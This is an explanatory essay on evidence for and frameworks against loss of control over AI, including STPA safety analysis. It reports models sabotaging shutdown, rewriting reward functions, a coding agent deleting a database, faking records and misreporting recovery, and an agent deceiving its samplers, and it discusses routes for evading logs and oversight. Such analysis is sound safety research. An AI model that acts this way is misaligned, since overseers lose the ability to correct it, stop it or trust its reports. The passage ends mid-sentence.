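"Weakly plausible" means that the evidence points towards the risk but has serious flaws. The grade is not a probability. Flaws in the evidence do not make the risk unlikely, just as a blurred X-ray showing a shadow does not make a tumour unlikely.

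Two experiments illustrate these flaws. To study self-preservation, Lynch and colleagues put 16 major models into crisis scenarios in which they faced shutdown, and some acted to prevent it. But the scenarios made a harmful act the only way for a model to preserve its goal, so the models may have been solving the problem they were given rather than trying to survive. To study reward hacking, Denison and colleagues trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat on. Some models then rewrote their own reward function, which nobody had trained them to do. They did this less than 1% of the time, but further training did not eliminate the behavior. The experiment shows that models can learn to tamper with their rewards, but not how often they would do so after ordinary training.

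The scale is also coarse. The raters chose "proceed with caution" for nearly four-fifths of their individual scores, and 20 of the 25 assessments fell into the two "weakly" categories. Persuasion, with two studies, has the same grade as strategic deception, with seven assessments. The last column of the table is more informative because, of the two, only deception stays weakly plausible under strict scoring.

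All three raters agreed on 60% of the scores, and there were only two cases where one chose "reasonable" and another chose "insufficient". Their judgements were not completely independent, because they could see AI models' suggestions about possible flaws in the studies.

The grades leave out passive loss of control and cover only models released up to mid-2025, which the group describes as one generation behind the most capable systems. The group also favoured influential studies, which are more likely to report striking results. This preference should have raised the grades, so it does not explain why they are low.

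Negative results probably go out of date faster than positive ones. A stronger model may well manage a task in 2026 that a model failed in 2025, but once one model can do a task, its successors usually can too. This matters most for situational awareness, the only property with a negative verdict. The best study, by Phuong and colleagues, found that models failed its tests, while the positive studies could not rule out memorisation. Whether a model is situationally aware or has memorised a test matters less for deciding whether to trust a safety test, because a model that recognises the test from memory can still behave differently in it.

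### Whether better tests are possible

Uuk and colleagues argue that responsible researchers may never be able to run realistic tests of the most dangerous properties. To find out for certain whether a model could copy itself across the internet and evade removal, someone would have to let it try. Weak evidence may therefore reflect limits on safe testing rather than a lack of ability in the model.

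This is convincing for replication, but it explains less of the group's own results than it seems to. None of the 25 assessments scored "reasonable" for external validity, but under the scoring rule a study could still get the top grade if its other two scores were "reasonable". Only one assessment scored "reasonable" for content validity, which researchers can often improve safely, for example by testing several forms of deception instead of one.

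Safe tests can also provide evidence against a danger more easily than evidence for it. Black and colleagues tested models on separate tasks that replication would require and found that the models fell short. A model that cannot do one of the necessary tasks in a sealed test environment probably cannot replicate outside it, but success on every task would not establish whether it could.

Researchers who explain weak evidence by saying that stronger evidence would be dangerous to collect take a risk, because the same explanation could protect almost any fear from criticism. They should say in advance which results from safe tests would make them less worried.

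### Complicated causes and long chains

The group also argues that risks with complicated causes may look less well evidenced than equally dangerous risks with simple causes, so regulators should not hold both to the same standard of evidence.

Testers can find out whether a chatbot gives usable instructions for making a poison by asking it and having a chemist check the answer. To assess loss of control, a regulator needs to know whether a system would act against its developers, whether it could get the access it needs, and whether people would fail to stop it. Each of these questions requires separate evidence, and the answers may depend on one another, so the overall case that loss of control is a risk looks weaker than it does for the poison example.

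But if every step has to happen, a longer chain is also a reason to think the outcome is less likely. The argument assumes that the two risks are equally dangerous, but the regulator is usually trying to find out whether they are. Asking for evidence about each step would be more sensible than accepting weaker evidence for the whole chain. Some steps, such as persuasion and replication, deserve study anyway because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, they also matter for deliberate misuse.

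Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he made public in 2021, shows what happens when someone puts numbers on a long chain. Carlsmith estimated the probability of six premises, each on the assumption that the earlier ones were true:

1. By 2070, it becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand their strategic situation: 65%.
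2. People have strong incentives to build and deploy them: 80%.
3. It is much harder to build systems that do not seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that do, but that still look attractive to deploy: 40%.
4. Some deployed systems seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage: 65%.
5. This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity: 40%.
6. The result is an existential catastrophe: 95%.

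Multiplying these gives:

0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

This is about 5%. Raising the two 40% estimates to 60% and leaving the rest alone more than doubles the result, to about 12%, yet few people could justify choosing 40% over 60% for either premise. In 2022, Carlsmith revised his own overall estimate to more than 10%.

A chain of premises can also make a risk look too small. Someone who is 90% sure of each of six premises multiplies them and gets only 53% for the conclusion. If she forgets that each estimate should assume the earlier premises are true, she may count the same doubt several times. The product also leaves out any way a catastrophe could happen without all six premises being true. Such a calculation is more useful for finding where two people disagree than for settling how likely the catastrophe is.

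### Three meanings of 5%

Carlsmith's first estimate was for an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports a similar figure. The median AI researcher surveyed gave a 5% probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. That question had no deadline and was not limited to power-seeking AI.

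Grace and colleagues asked other respondents about a narrower event, in which the same outcome happens because people cannot control advanced AI. The median answer was 10%. A narrower event cannot be more probable than a broader one that includes it. Different people answered the two questions, so no one necessarily contradicted themselves, but the wording may have affected the answers as much as the respondents' knowledge did.

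In February 2026, Tkeshelashvili and colleagues wrote that even a 5% probability of the worst case should make decision-makers treat loss of control as a security priority. The 5% is a threshold for concern, not an estimate, and it has no time frame either. Someone who saw all three figures might think several groups had independently reached the same answer.

Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards* reports that the international review found that experts disagree widely about how likely loss of control is.

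Experts who give the same probability of loss of control may have different reasons for it. Suppose two experts both say 1%, one because she doubts that AI will become capable enough and the other because he trusts the monitoring. A reader who sees only the number can't tell that a much more capable model should worry her or that a failed monitor should worry him.

### Limiting what a system can reach

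Stix and colleagues propose a way to act without estimating the risk of loss of control. They also set aside the question of which capabilities would cause it, because researchers disagree about which ones matter and how much of each would be dangerous. For example, some think an AI system would have to copy itself to escape control, and others do not. Companies also measure similar capabilities differently. To judge how far AI could take over AI research, Anthropic asked whether a system could fully automate an entry-level researcher's work, whereas Google DeepMind asked whether AI had substantially sped up AI progress.

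Instead, they recommend controlling the conditions in which people use a system. They divide these into three parts:

- The deployment context is what the system is for and where people use it. In the same army, one system might transcribe old documents and another might help to choose targets.
- Affordances are the resources and opportunities available to the system, such as an internet connection or the means to run code.
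- Permissions are what it may do with them. A system might be able to open a social media site but have permission only to read posts.

An operator should ask whether the task requires each affordance, grant only the permissions it needs, and check whether a failure could spread to connected systems. The group treats critical infrastructure, the military and AI research as high-stakes contexts. It would rule out some uses, such as direct control of nuclear weapons, whatever the benefits.

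Much of this is practical today and doesn't require people to agree about the future. But Stix and colleagues acknowledge two weaknesses. Restrictions make a system less useful, so companies and governments will be tempted to loosen them. More advanced systems might also persuade people to give them more access, or find a way around the restrictions.

The framework asks operators to consider every action an affordance could enable. This is manageable for a system that can only email three colleagues, but impossible for one that can run arbitrary code. What such a system could achieve depends on how capable it is, so operators still have to assess its capabilities. The framework is also less helpful for passive loss of control. A hospital could restrict every permission correctly and still have no staff who remember how to work without the system.

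Stix and colleagues expect the restrictions to give way eventually. Society would then be in a "state of vulnerability", in which a capable enough system has the access it needs to cause loss of control, and a malfunction or misaligned goal could trigger it. They argue that unless the chance of such a trigger is zero, every deployment carries some risk of loss of control.

The chance of an eventual disaster depends on how the risk changes from one deployment to the next. If each of 1,000 deployments had an independent 0.1% chance of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster would be about 63%. But if the chance started at 0.1% and halved with each deployment, the total could never exceed 0.2%, however many deployments followed. So the claim that disaster will come eventually also depends on a forecast of whether safeguards will improve faster than the danger grows.

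### Watching for warning signs

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues suggest watching for signs of trouble instead. They borrow a method that American intelligence agencies developed during the Cold War to spot preparations for an attack, such as troop and equipment movements. An "indicator" is something that would be worrying if it happened, and an "indication" is evidence that it has happened. They propose seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised resource acquisition, goal misgeneralisation, and gradual drift in a model's behaviour.

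The indications determine a warning level:

- Level 0: AI systems operate normally, with no indications anywhere.
- Level 1: indications appear only in research or controlled tests.
- Level 2: isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator.
- Level 3: several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern.
- Level 4: incidents are widespread, three or more indicators appear in one case, a system conceals what it is doing, and measurable harm occurs.
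- Level 5: control mechanisms have fundamentally failed, corrections do not work, and harm occurs at scale.

The group takes no position on the current level, but one of their examples rules out Levels 0 and 1 because it happened in real use. In 2025, a coding agent deleted a production database. By their account, the agent also created more than 4,000 fake user records to hide the deletion and falsely claimed that nobody could restore the data.

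As an isolated incident, the deletion fits Level 2. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues find three indicators in it (deception, self-preservation and scheming), along with concealment and harm, all of which appear in the description of Level 4. They do not make clear how many of the conditions must hold at once. Apollo placed the same deletion in its mildest category. Officials would need a clearer rule before they could use the levels to decide how to respond.

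An indication also doesn't show why something happened. The group sees a rudimentary logic of self-preservation in the fake records, although the agent may just have been trying to make the database pass its checks. The group also cites Palisade Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour and found that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 trials. When Palisade stated more clearly that shutdown took priority, some models sabotaged the mechanism less often but still did so. Confusion about which instruction took priority may explain part of the result. If so, clearer instructions would help, whereas a model that resisted shutdown in order to keep running would need stronger restraints.

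Tkeshelashvili and colleagues identify three limits of their own work. Loss of control might happen in a way that nobody has thought to watch for, people may already be using the systems everywhere by Level 4, and an AI system may act too fast for anyone to respond to the warning. A low level may also mean that nobody is looking, since the group expects deceptive behaviour to go unnoticed for longer where there is little oversight.

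All seven indicators concern the behaviour of AI systems, so a government department could hand every important decision to a system that always followed instructions and still trigger none of them.

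## How safety engineers analyse loss of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), developed a general theory of how people lose control of complicated systems. She named it the System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes (STAMP). In STAMP, safety is a property of the whole system, which includes machines, software, staff, managers and regulators. These people and machines keep the system safe by enforcing limits called safety constraints. For example, aircraft must stay a minimum distance apart, and a chemical plant must not release toxic gas. An accident happens when the people and machines responsible for a constraint fail to enforce it.

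Engineers put the theory into practice with System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding possible accidents before they happen. Both the theory and the method come from industries such as aviation, and researchers have only recently started to apply them to advanced AI.

### Accidents in which nothing breaks

*STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) describes how engineers traditionally analyse safety by splitting a system into components, estimating how often each will fail, and combining the estimates into a figure for the whole. Alternatively, they trace the chain of events that leads to an accident. For example, moisture gets into a tank and corrodes it, the weakened metal gives way under pressure, and flying fragments injure someone. An engineer who knows the chain can break it, perhaps by using thicker metal.

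This works well if the parts fail independently. In 2013, two lithium-ion batteries on aircraft malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had calculated that a battery cell would vent only once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had a system for clearing smoke, but the malfunction also cut power to that system. Multiplying the probability of a battery fault by the probability of a ventilation fault would therefore have greatly underestimated the risk of both happening together.

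Sometimes a system fails even though every part works as its designers intended. In Washington state, a car rental company installed an anti-theft device that disabled any car that moved while its engine was off. When customers took these cars on ferries, the ferries' movement triggered the device, and the disabled cars halted the ferry service until enough tow trucks arrived.

The loss of the Mars Polar Lander spacecraft is a more expensive example. Its software had to shut down the descent engines as soon as sensors in the legs detected the ground. It was normal for these sensors to give false signals while the legs were unfolding, but the software's requirements did not mention this. The software engineers had started the program early to even out the load on the processor, so it was already running when the legs unfolded. It registered the false signals as a landing and shut down the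 engines 40 metres above the surface.

Thomas (2024) traces the crash backwards from the dangerous act, the computer's command to disable the thrusters in mid-air. The computer gave this command because its process model, the information it held about the state of the spacecraft, was wrong. The process model was wrong because vibration in the legs had caused the sensors to indicate a touchdown. A second sensor of the same type would probably have sent the same false signal.

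Someone looking for the root cause could blame the vibration, the missing requirement or the decision to start the program early. Each answer is partly right, because changing any one of the three might have saved the lander. Sourbut goes further, claiming that a disaster never has a single root cause. Whether that is true depends on what counts as a cause, but the claim is useful in practice. If investigators stop at the vibration, their findings will only improve the leg design, and the next spacecraft may crash because the programmers weren't told about something else.

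Slides from INCOSE, the International Council on Systems Engineering, distinguish safety from reliability. A car that will not start is unreliable but hurts nobody, while the lander's software met its requirements and still destroyed the spacecraft. Engineers can find unreliable parts with failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), by listing the ways each part could fail and what would follow. Another traditional method is fault tree analysis, in which they start with an accident and work back to the combinations of failures that could cause it. The slides recommend STPA for systems that are reliable but still dangerous.

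In STAMP, "loss of control" has a much broader meaning than in most AI policy. It covers any system that violates its safety constraints, including the lander and a burst tank. The theory therefore can't settle which AI incidents a company should have to report. An accident with a simple cause wouldn't refute STAMP either, because Leveson and Thomas include chains of failures in what it covers. A model that fits every accident is useful only if it helps people find dangers they would otherwise miss.

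### Drawing who controls whom

An analyst who uses STAMP draws a control structure, which is a diagram of who constrains whom and how information gets back to those in control. Air traffic control is a simple example. If every airline chose its own routes and times, they might all try to land at Heathrow at five o'clock. Air traffic controllers limit what pilots may do, watch the result and adjust their instructions, without flying the aircraft themselves. Leveson and Thomas also count law, insurance, workplace culture and self-interest as forms of control.

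Sourbut adapts one of Leveson's diagrams to AI. The bottom level contains an AI agent and its user, who may be a person or an organisation. The company's research and development division produces the agent, and its deployment and monitoring division controls the agent once people are using it. Company leadership oversees both divisions. The level above leadership is society, which includes regulators, courts, insurers and public associations. Limits and instructions should pass down through these levels, and information should pass back up.

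Sourbut's advice is to "think up the chain". Suppose an agent emails a patient's medical records to the wrong address. An engineer might only retrain the agent to check addresses, which would leave the decisions made above it unchanged. Somebody in deployment let the agent send attachments without approval, the company's leaders may have refused to pay for reviewers, and the regulator may never have asked about either decision. At each level, an analyst can ask what the people in charge could see, whether they understood it, how they decided, and what they had the power to do. The regulator, for example, might have had a full report and the power to fine the company, but no staff who could understand the report.

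An analyst can also zoom in on one part of the diagram. "Deployment and monitoring" might contain a program that scans the agent's actions, a night shift that reads the program's alerts, and a manager who is the only person who can suspend the agent. If the manager is asleep when an alert arrives, the agent may keep running until morning, a problem the simpler diagram would not reveal. The analyst can also zoom out to treat several companies as one industry, and ask whether a regulator could restrain them all when each is afraid of falling behind.

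Sourbut admits that his diagram leaves out a huge amount of detail, and that choosing which systems to include is an art. A diagram can also make oversight look more solid than it is, because it is easy to draw a line between a regulator and a company. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Aurelio Carlucci and colleagues looked for connections that existing documents do not support. They drew on the safety policies that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind publish, along with other company reports and legislation, to describe how a generic AI company governs itself. Then they checked whether each decision in that description had someone to make it.

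Several did not. For example, the documents named someone with the authority to expand a model's use but nobody with the authority to cut it back. Carlucci and colleagues caution that companies may have given someone this authority without disclosing it. An omission from a public document is weak evidence that the company lacks a control, but outsiders cannot rely on the control unless they can check that it exists.

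### The four steps of STPA

The first step is to decide what to prevent. The people with a stake in the system name the losses, such as deaths, pollution or leaked secrets, and the analyst lists the hazards that could lead to them. For a nuclear power plant, the hazard is the release of radioactive material, because the designers can control whether the plant releases any but not the wind that might carry it to a city. Reversing the hazard gives the safety constraint that the plant must not release radioactive material. The analyst can add constraints on what must happen if a release occurs.

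Leveson and Thomas warn against describing a hazard with words such as "unsafe" or "unintended". "The aircraft experiences unsafe flight" doesn't tell a designer what to prevent, whereas "two aircraft fly closer together than the minimum distance" does. "Humans lose control of the AI" is also a badly written hazard by this standard. An analyst would have to write something like "the agent can still change live records after an operator has ordered it to stop". Requiring this specificity is the main way STPA helps with the dispute over definitions, because two officials who disagree about what "loss of control" means can still agree on whether an agent could get into that state and whether they want to prevent it.

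In the second step, the analyst draws the control structure, starting with a few large boxes and adding detail later. Carlucci and colleagues expect that analysts using the same sources would plausibly draw different structures and identify different hazards. They consider this normal for such methods, which make an analyst's judgements easier to check but do not remove them. This defence is reasonable if someone checks those judgements.

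The third step is to take each control action in the structure and ask when it would create a hazard. Thomas (2013) lists four possibilities, which an operator's order to suspend an AI agent can illustrate:

- The operator fails to give an order that safety requires. The agent is deleting files, and nobody suspends it.
- The operator gives an order that creates a hazard. She suspends the agent while it is moving patients' records to a new system, and doctors can find only half of them.
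- The operator gives the right order too early or too late. She suspends the agent when the files have already gone.
- The operator ends the action too soon or continues it for too long. She lets the agent start again before anyone knows why it was deleting files.

These are unsafe control actions. An off switch is not always enough, as the missing patient records show, because a safe shutdown may require the agent to finish or undo its current task. In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Steve Barrett and colleagues expect errors of timing and duration to be particularly hard to overcome with AI, which may act much faster than the people supervising it.

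The last step is to write loss scenarios, which explain why each unsafe control action might happen and why people or machines might not carry out a safe one properly. Carlucci and colleagues give the example of a safety team that shuts down an agent only after it has produced something harmful. The team may have recognised the danger at once but had to wait for approval, or the warning may have been stuck in a queue. In both cases, the shutdown could come too late even if the command worked and every employee followed the rules.

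Finding such scenarios takes imagination. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) proposes a more formal way of writing them, partly to help new practitioners, who may get stuck, and partly to help reviewers find gaps. Carlucci and colleagues had a language model suggest scenarios, but warn that this can skew which ones analysts consider. Barrett and colleagues say that no hazard analysis technique they know of guarantees that analysts will find everything.

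### Watching chats for bomb threats

Barrett and colleagues demonstrate their approach on a hypothetical case. A national intelligence agency uses a legal intercept to access the chat groups of people it suspects of being drawn to terrorism. An AI agent with access to the internet, news feeds and other intelligence monitors the chats and alerts an intelligence officer to any conversation in which someone is planning a bombing.

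Other staff supervise the system by reading samples of flagged and unflagged chats and comparing the agent's flags with threats they learn about from other sources. If the agent performs badly, they can update it, change the terms it looks for, or add another round of screening.

The loss in this case is a bomb exploding in a crowded area, and the hazard is an unidentified bombing threat. The supervisors can contribute to this hazard by leaving an inadequate agent in service, making an unnecessary update that causes new errors, acting too late, or putting the agent back into service because they wrongly believe it is safe.

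Barrett and colleagues explain these mistakes by working through the control loop, the cycle in which supervisors get information, decide what to do and act. The controller is the group of supervisors, and the controlled process is the monitoring system, including the agent. An actuator carries out the supervisors' decisions, and a sensor brings information back to them. In this example, people do both jobs with the help of computers. Every row of the table starts from the same loss and hazard.

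| Part of the loop | How a threat goes unidentified | Causal factor | Feature of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Supervisors notice errors but do not correct the agent | They have come to depend on it | High value, which creates dependence |
| Controller | Supervisors add a keyword, and the agent gets worse at detecting threats | They could not predict what the change would do | Opacity |
| Actuator | An update arrives after the suspects have changed their code words | Testing and approval take time | None needed |
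| Controlled process | The agent does not flag chats if this would identify the speakers | Its training made it value privacy highly, and the supervisors do not know this | Agency: it acts on its own priorities |
| Sensor | The agent behaves well only on the chats it expects supervisors to read | The samples give the supervisors a false picture | Deception |

The late update could happen just as easily if the agency used an ordinary keyword-search program. The other problems are more specific to AI. Barrett and colleagues drew them from a longer, general table that links features of AI to failures in each part of the loop.

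Speed mainly affects the controller. If an AI system acts faster than its supervisors can react, they have to predict what it will do, and their predictions may be wrong. Opacity makes it hard to learn what the system is doing and to foresee the effect of a change. Dependence can stop people from using a control that still works. For example, a company may know that it should take a system offline but be unwilling to lose the revenue.

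Supervisors may also be wrong about the system's goals. If their tests do not reveal that it is misaligned, they may keep it running when they should stop it. If they underestimate its abilities, their safeguards will be too weak, and if they overestimate them, they may rely on it for a job it cannot do. Overestimating an AI system can lead to disaster even when the system is neither intelligent nor hostile.

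People can read the table in either direction. An engineer who runs a particular system can start with a hazard and look for its causes, while a regulator can start with a feature such as deception and look for where it might do harm.

In one of the scenarios, disobedience makes the system safer. The agent learns that patterns in the chats predict bomb plots better than the supervisors' keywords, so it stops relying on the keywords. The supervisors notice that it is ignoring some keywords and force it to comply, which makes the agency more likely to miss a threat. The agent's disobedience would probably count as loss of control under the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, but in STPA the unsafe control action is the supervisors' correction. Both descriptions are useful, since the supervisors may have no way to tell this agent from one that ignores the keywords for a worse reason. If they let agents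 disobey whenever the agents seem to know better, they may lose the ability to correct agents that are wrong.

The case also shows how much an analysis depends on its list of losses. Barrett and colleagues list only the explosion, so an agent that protects people's privacy appears only as a fault. If the suspects or a civil liberties group had helped to write the list, it might have included innocent people coming under investigation, and the same agent might have looked like a safeguard. One row of the full table mentions people affected by false alarms, but the analysis does not define a corresponding hazard. Analysts using STPA must state whose losses they are counting, but the method provides no way to decide whose losses ought to count.

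The method also does not solve alignment, which Barrett and colleagues explicitly leave aside. An analyst can note that an agent may have a hidden goal, trace how this would mislead its supervisors, and conclude that they need a way to detect it, but someone still has to invent one.

Barrett and colleagues found their framework easy to apply, and many rows of the general table fitted the case. But they designed both the table and the case, and they did not compare their results with another method's. The demonstration makes it plausible that the table is a useful set of prompts, but it cannot show whether an experienced intelligence officer working without the table would have missed anything it lists.

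### Whether STPA finds more than older methods

Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional methods, STPA found all the scenarios that the others did and many more, often ones that involved software or in which nothing failed. In some comparisons, they say, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA led them to its cause. This would be impressive evidence, because the analysts could not have tailored their work to fit the accident. However, Leveson and Thomas helped develop STPA, and their handbook deliberately leaves out most references, so a reader can't tell from it how many such tests there were or who ran them.

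Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) describe one test in more detail in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*. They divided 21 students into three groups of seven and gave them three systems to analyse: train doors, anti-lock brakes and equipment that warns pilots of a possible collision. Each group used STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, each on a different system. The students had two hours of training in each method and then up to two hours to list safety requirements for the software.

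| Method | Share of all requirements listed | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The students listed the most requirements with STPA, but they also took the longest. They spent about 23% longer with STPA than with FMEA and listed about 36% more requirements, so the extra time probably does not explain the whole difference. They found the three methods about equally easy to use and understand.

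These figures are weaker evidence for STPA than they first appear. The shares in the first column add up to 100%, which suggests that Abdulkhaleq and Wagner combined the three lists without removing duplicates. If so, the column shows that students wrote more requirements with STPA, but not that they found any that the other methods missed. The share of types covered is better evidence of breadth, but Abdulkhaleq and Wagner based the types partly on Leveson's own list of control flaws, which may have given STPA an advantage. The groups also produced only nine reports, three for each method.

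The experiment moderately supports the claim that STPA helps people find more. It counts against the handbook's claim that STPA takes much less time and far fewer resources, at least for beginners. Professionals who already know the method may work faster.

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also describe how Leveson and colleagues compared STPA with the aviation industry's recommended process, using an aircraft's wheel brakes. With STPA, Leveson's team identified hazards that the industry's process had omitted, especially ones involving software, people and operations, where STAMP would lead one to expect a difference. The comparison would be more convincing if researchers with no stake in the method had made it.

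A long list of dangers is also less useful if another team would have written a different one, or if many of the dangers are not real. *Methodological issues in systems Human Factors and Ergonomics*, by Salmon, Read and colleagues, reports a lack of evidence on the reliability and validity of systems methods in general, and a shortage of methods that can predict behaviour. Engineers use a related method, CAST, to investigate past accidents with STAMP. Hulme, Stanton and colleagues tested CAST and two other systems methods in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, and concluded that researchers need to show more clearly that such methods work before people can use them with confidence. This result is a reason to test STPA in the same way, though it does not transfer directly, because explaining a past accident is a different task from anticipating a future one.

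There is even less evidence on AI. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) adapted STPA to AI systems through a series of case studies and turned the lessons into a guideline called PHASE. Mylius (2025) applied STPA to an AI system and found that it can reveal causes that less structured methods may miss. Carlucci and colleagues found dangers in delays, procedures and unclear responsibilities, which testing a model on its own would not reveal. So researchers can use STPA on AI and get findings that look worth following up, but nobody has yet shown that AI companies that use it have fewer accidents. The research community is also small. Sean Fillingham, for example, worked on both Barrett's study and Carlucci's.

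### A list without likelihoods

Carlucci and colleagues considered several older methods before choosing STPA and two related methods. They rejected fault trees partly because a gradual loss of control may have no clear triggering event. They rejected FMEA because it deals with how individual parts fail and is less suited to dangers that arise from interactions between them. They also considered assigning a probability to each step towards a loss of control, as Carlsmith did, but found no established way to choose the steps and too little evidence to support the probabilities.

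STPA neither needs nor produces these numbers. It counts a state as a hazard however rare the conditions in which it would lead to a loss, so it produces a list of things that could go wrong without indicating which are likely. Carlucci and colleagues chose not to rank the items on their list because estimates from public information would have looked more precise than they were.

Leveson and Thomas point out that analysts can at least rank their findings by how serious the associated loss is, since every finding traces back to a loss. This is less helpful for loss of control over AI, because many of the findings may trace back to the same catastrophe. A safety team that can make only one improvement this year therefore has to judge which danger is most likely. A company could judge this better than outsiders can, using its own records of incidents, alerts and reviews.

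The lack of probabilities matters less when a fix is cheap. If an analyst finds that nobody can suspend an agent overnight because the only person able to do it is asleep, the company can train a second person without first estimating the chance of an overnight disaster. The lack is a serious problem when the fix would erase a company's one-year lead over its competitors, because executives will want to know how much the fix would reduce the risk.

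### Systems that nobody could control

Barrett and colleagues analysed one simple arrangement in detail, in which people supervise a system that contains AI while it operates. They left out systems in which an AI is itself the controller, AI agents that collude with one another, systems that modify their own training, and most of the management and regulation above the supervisors. Some of the most frightening scenarios involve what they left out, so the table may not cover them.

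Barrett and colleagues do offer a reason to think that STPA might extend to very capable AI. Engineers have applied it to organisations in which a chief executive controls thousands of people who can collectively do far more than she can. In that sense, a weaker intelligence already controls a stronger one. The comparison shows that a controller need not be able to do everything the controlled process does. But employees have different interests from one another, talk to journalists, and need their salaries. Thousands of copies of one AI model might share the same flaw and have none of these restraints. Barrett and colleagues note that AI may also differ from people in its speed and the scale on which it could deceive.

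They also consider the more basic objection that some future AI might be impossible to control, in theory or in practice, so drawing a control structure for it would seem pointless. They reply that the exercise could help designers understand that the system is uncontrollable and that they should therefore not build it.

This reply is convincing when the analyst finds a constraint that nobody can enforce. Suppose an agent could do irreversible damage within a second, and the people who could stop it need ten minutes. The designers can see the problem without knowing anything about the agent's goals. If they cannot slow the agent down, make the damage reversible or build an automatic stop, they have a good reason not to build it, or at least not to give it the access that would let it do the damage. They can discover this early if they follow Leveson and Thomas's recommendation to start STPA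 while the system is still a concept.

Other cases are harder to judge, because a better team might find a workable control structure where the first team failed. A team may also make the opposite, more dangerous mistake of drawing a structure that looks adequate because nobody on the team has foreseen what the AI could do. This becomes more likely as AI becomes more capable, so the method is least reliable for the most capable systems, where the objection is strongest. STPA can identify some uncontrollable systems, but a completed analysis doesn't prove that a system is controllable.

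The reply also fits poorly with Barrett and colleagues' stated purpose. They write that their framework is meant only to help people reason about control if more capable systems exist, not to answer whether anyone should train or deploy them. An analyst may well find a reason not to build something, but whether anyone acts on it depends on who bears the burden of proof. If a developer must show, before starting work, that it can enforce every constraint, a single unanswered question could stop the project. If critics must instead show that control is impossible, the developer can carry on without answering it.

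## How AI can weaken its own oversight over time

In a control structure, society should set limits on companies, and companies should set limits on their machines. Most machines, such as valves and aircraft, cannot interfere with this, even when they fail. Sourbut thinks AI is special because it can, at least in principle, affect any level of the structure that should constrain it. For example, it might persuade a minister, mislead an inspector or design its own successor, either because it has a misaligned objective or because somebody told it to.

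He therefore sees loss of control as a breach at one or more levels, followed by escalation. The breach could be an agent's escape from a test environment, a reckless decision to release a system, a court ruling or a law that weakens oversight, or a failure to pass a law in time. Each breach can make the next one easier to commit or harder to notice. Historians might later agree on a point of no return, but a series of earlier events would have brought society to it.

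### Routes at each level

Voters can demand restraints on a dangerous system only if they know it is dangerous. AI propaganda could make it harder for them to find out, by spreading false claims or making people distrust true ones. AI could also weaken oversight more directly, through lobbying. A company that uses AI to draft bills, argue cases and win over politicians may get a rule changed instead of breaking it, which would leave regulators and courts with less power to restrain the company.

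Sourbut thinks people pay too little attention to what happens inside AI companies when AI takes over the research. If 200 people build a system, any of them might notice a skipped safety test and tell a manager or a newspaper. If each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one speaks up is about 98%. If AI does most of the work and only five people direct it, the chance falls to about 10%. These figures are rough because real colleagues influence one another. The chance can fall this way without the AI deceiving anyone. Sourbut adds that small groups may be easier to coerce or corrupt, and more prone to rash decisions. A misaligned system could also sabotage the research directly, for example by hiding a flaw in its successor.

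Staff who monitor an AI system in use rely on logs and on limits on what it can access. A system that obtained extra permissions could alter the logs, and a copy running on someone else's computers would not appear in them. Unlike most tools, an AI system could also trick or coerce its users, for example by persuading one to give it a password.

Sourbut does not estimate how likely any of this is, but his list helps explain how problems at one level could spread to another. Suppose a company automates its safety research, and the few remaining researchers miss a flaw in the program that scans the logs. The monitoring team then sees fewer incidents, and the company's leaders sincerely tell the regulator that the system is behaving well. The regulator drops a reporting rule, and the next flaw becomes harder to find. But Chin and colleagues point out that people can lose control at a lower level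 and keep it at higher ones. In this example, an outside auditor might have found the flaw before the regulator acted.

### Controls that decay without a hostile AI

No human or AI in that example was trying to weaken oversight. Leveson found that oversight weakened in similar ways in older industries. According to Barrett and colleagues in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, she reports that organisations often become complacent when they have had no failures, and that the people in charge may still picture a system as it used to be. Weaknesses accumulate until some event exposes several at once.

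Years without a serious accident are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. An arrangement with a 5% chance of a serious accident each year still has about a 60% chance of going ten years without one. Barrett and colleagues warn that governments could relax AI rules because they take such a period as proof that the rules were unnecessary. They recommend regular audits, along with formal checks whenever someone changes the system. This is sensible advice, although an organisation that has become complacent about safety may also neglect its audits.

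Rules can also become inadequate without anyone changing them. If a regulator takes three years to write a rule and companies release a new generation of AI systems every six months, the rule will arrive six generations late. The regulator could work faster by writing vaguer rules, but companies may not be able to turn these into practical limits. Reaching a consensus takes even longer, because governments, companies and campaigners tolerate different amounts of risk and know different things about what AI can do.

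By the time the rule arrives, people may depend on the technology too much to accept it. Investors will resist limits that reduce their returns, and a director who has staked her reputation on the system may be slow to admit it has a problem. People may also stop learning to do the work themselves. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) predicts that this will begin before AI can do the work, because fewer people will train for a job they expect a machine to take. The resulting shortage of skilled people gives employers another reason to automate.

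### A toy model of the vicious cycle

A small model makes the cycle easier to follow. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not come from any real organisation. Let p be the share of breaches that the people in charge catch in one period. Missed breaches weaken oversight, for example by corrupting the logs, while routine repairs strengthen it. The share that people catch in the next period is:

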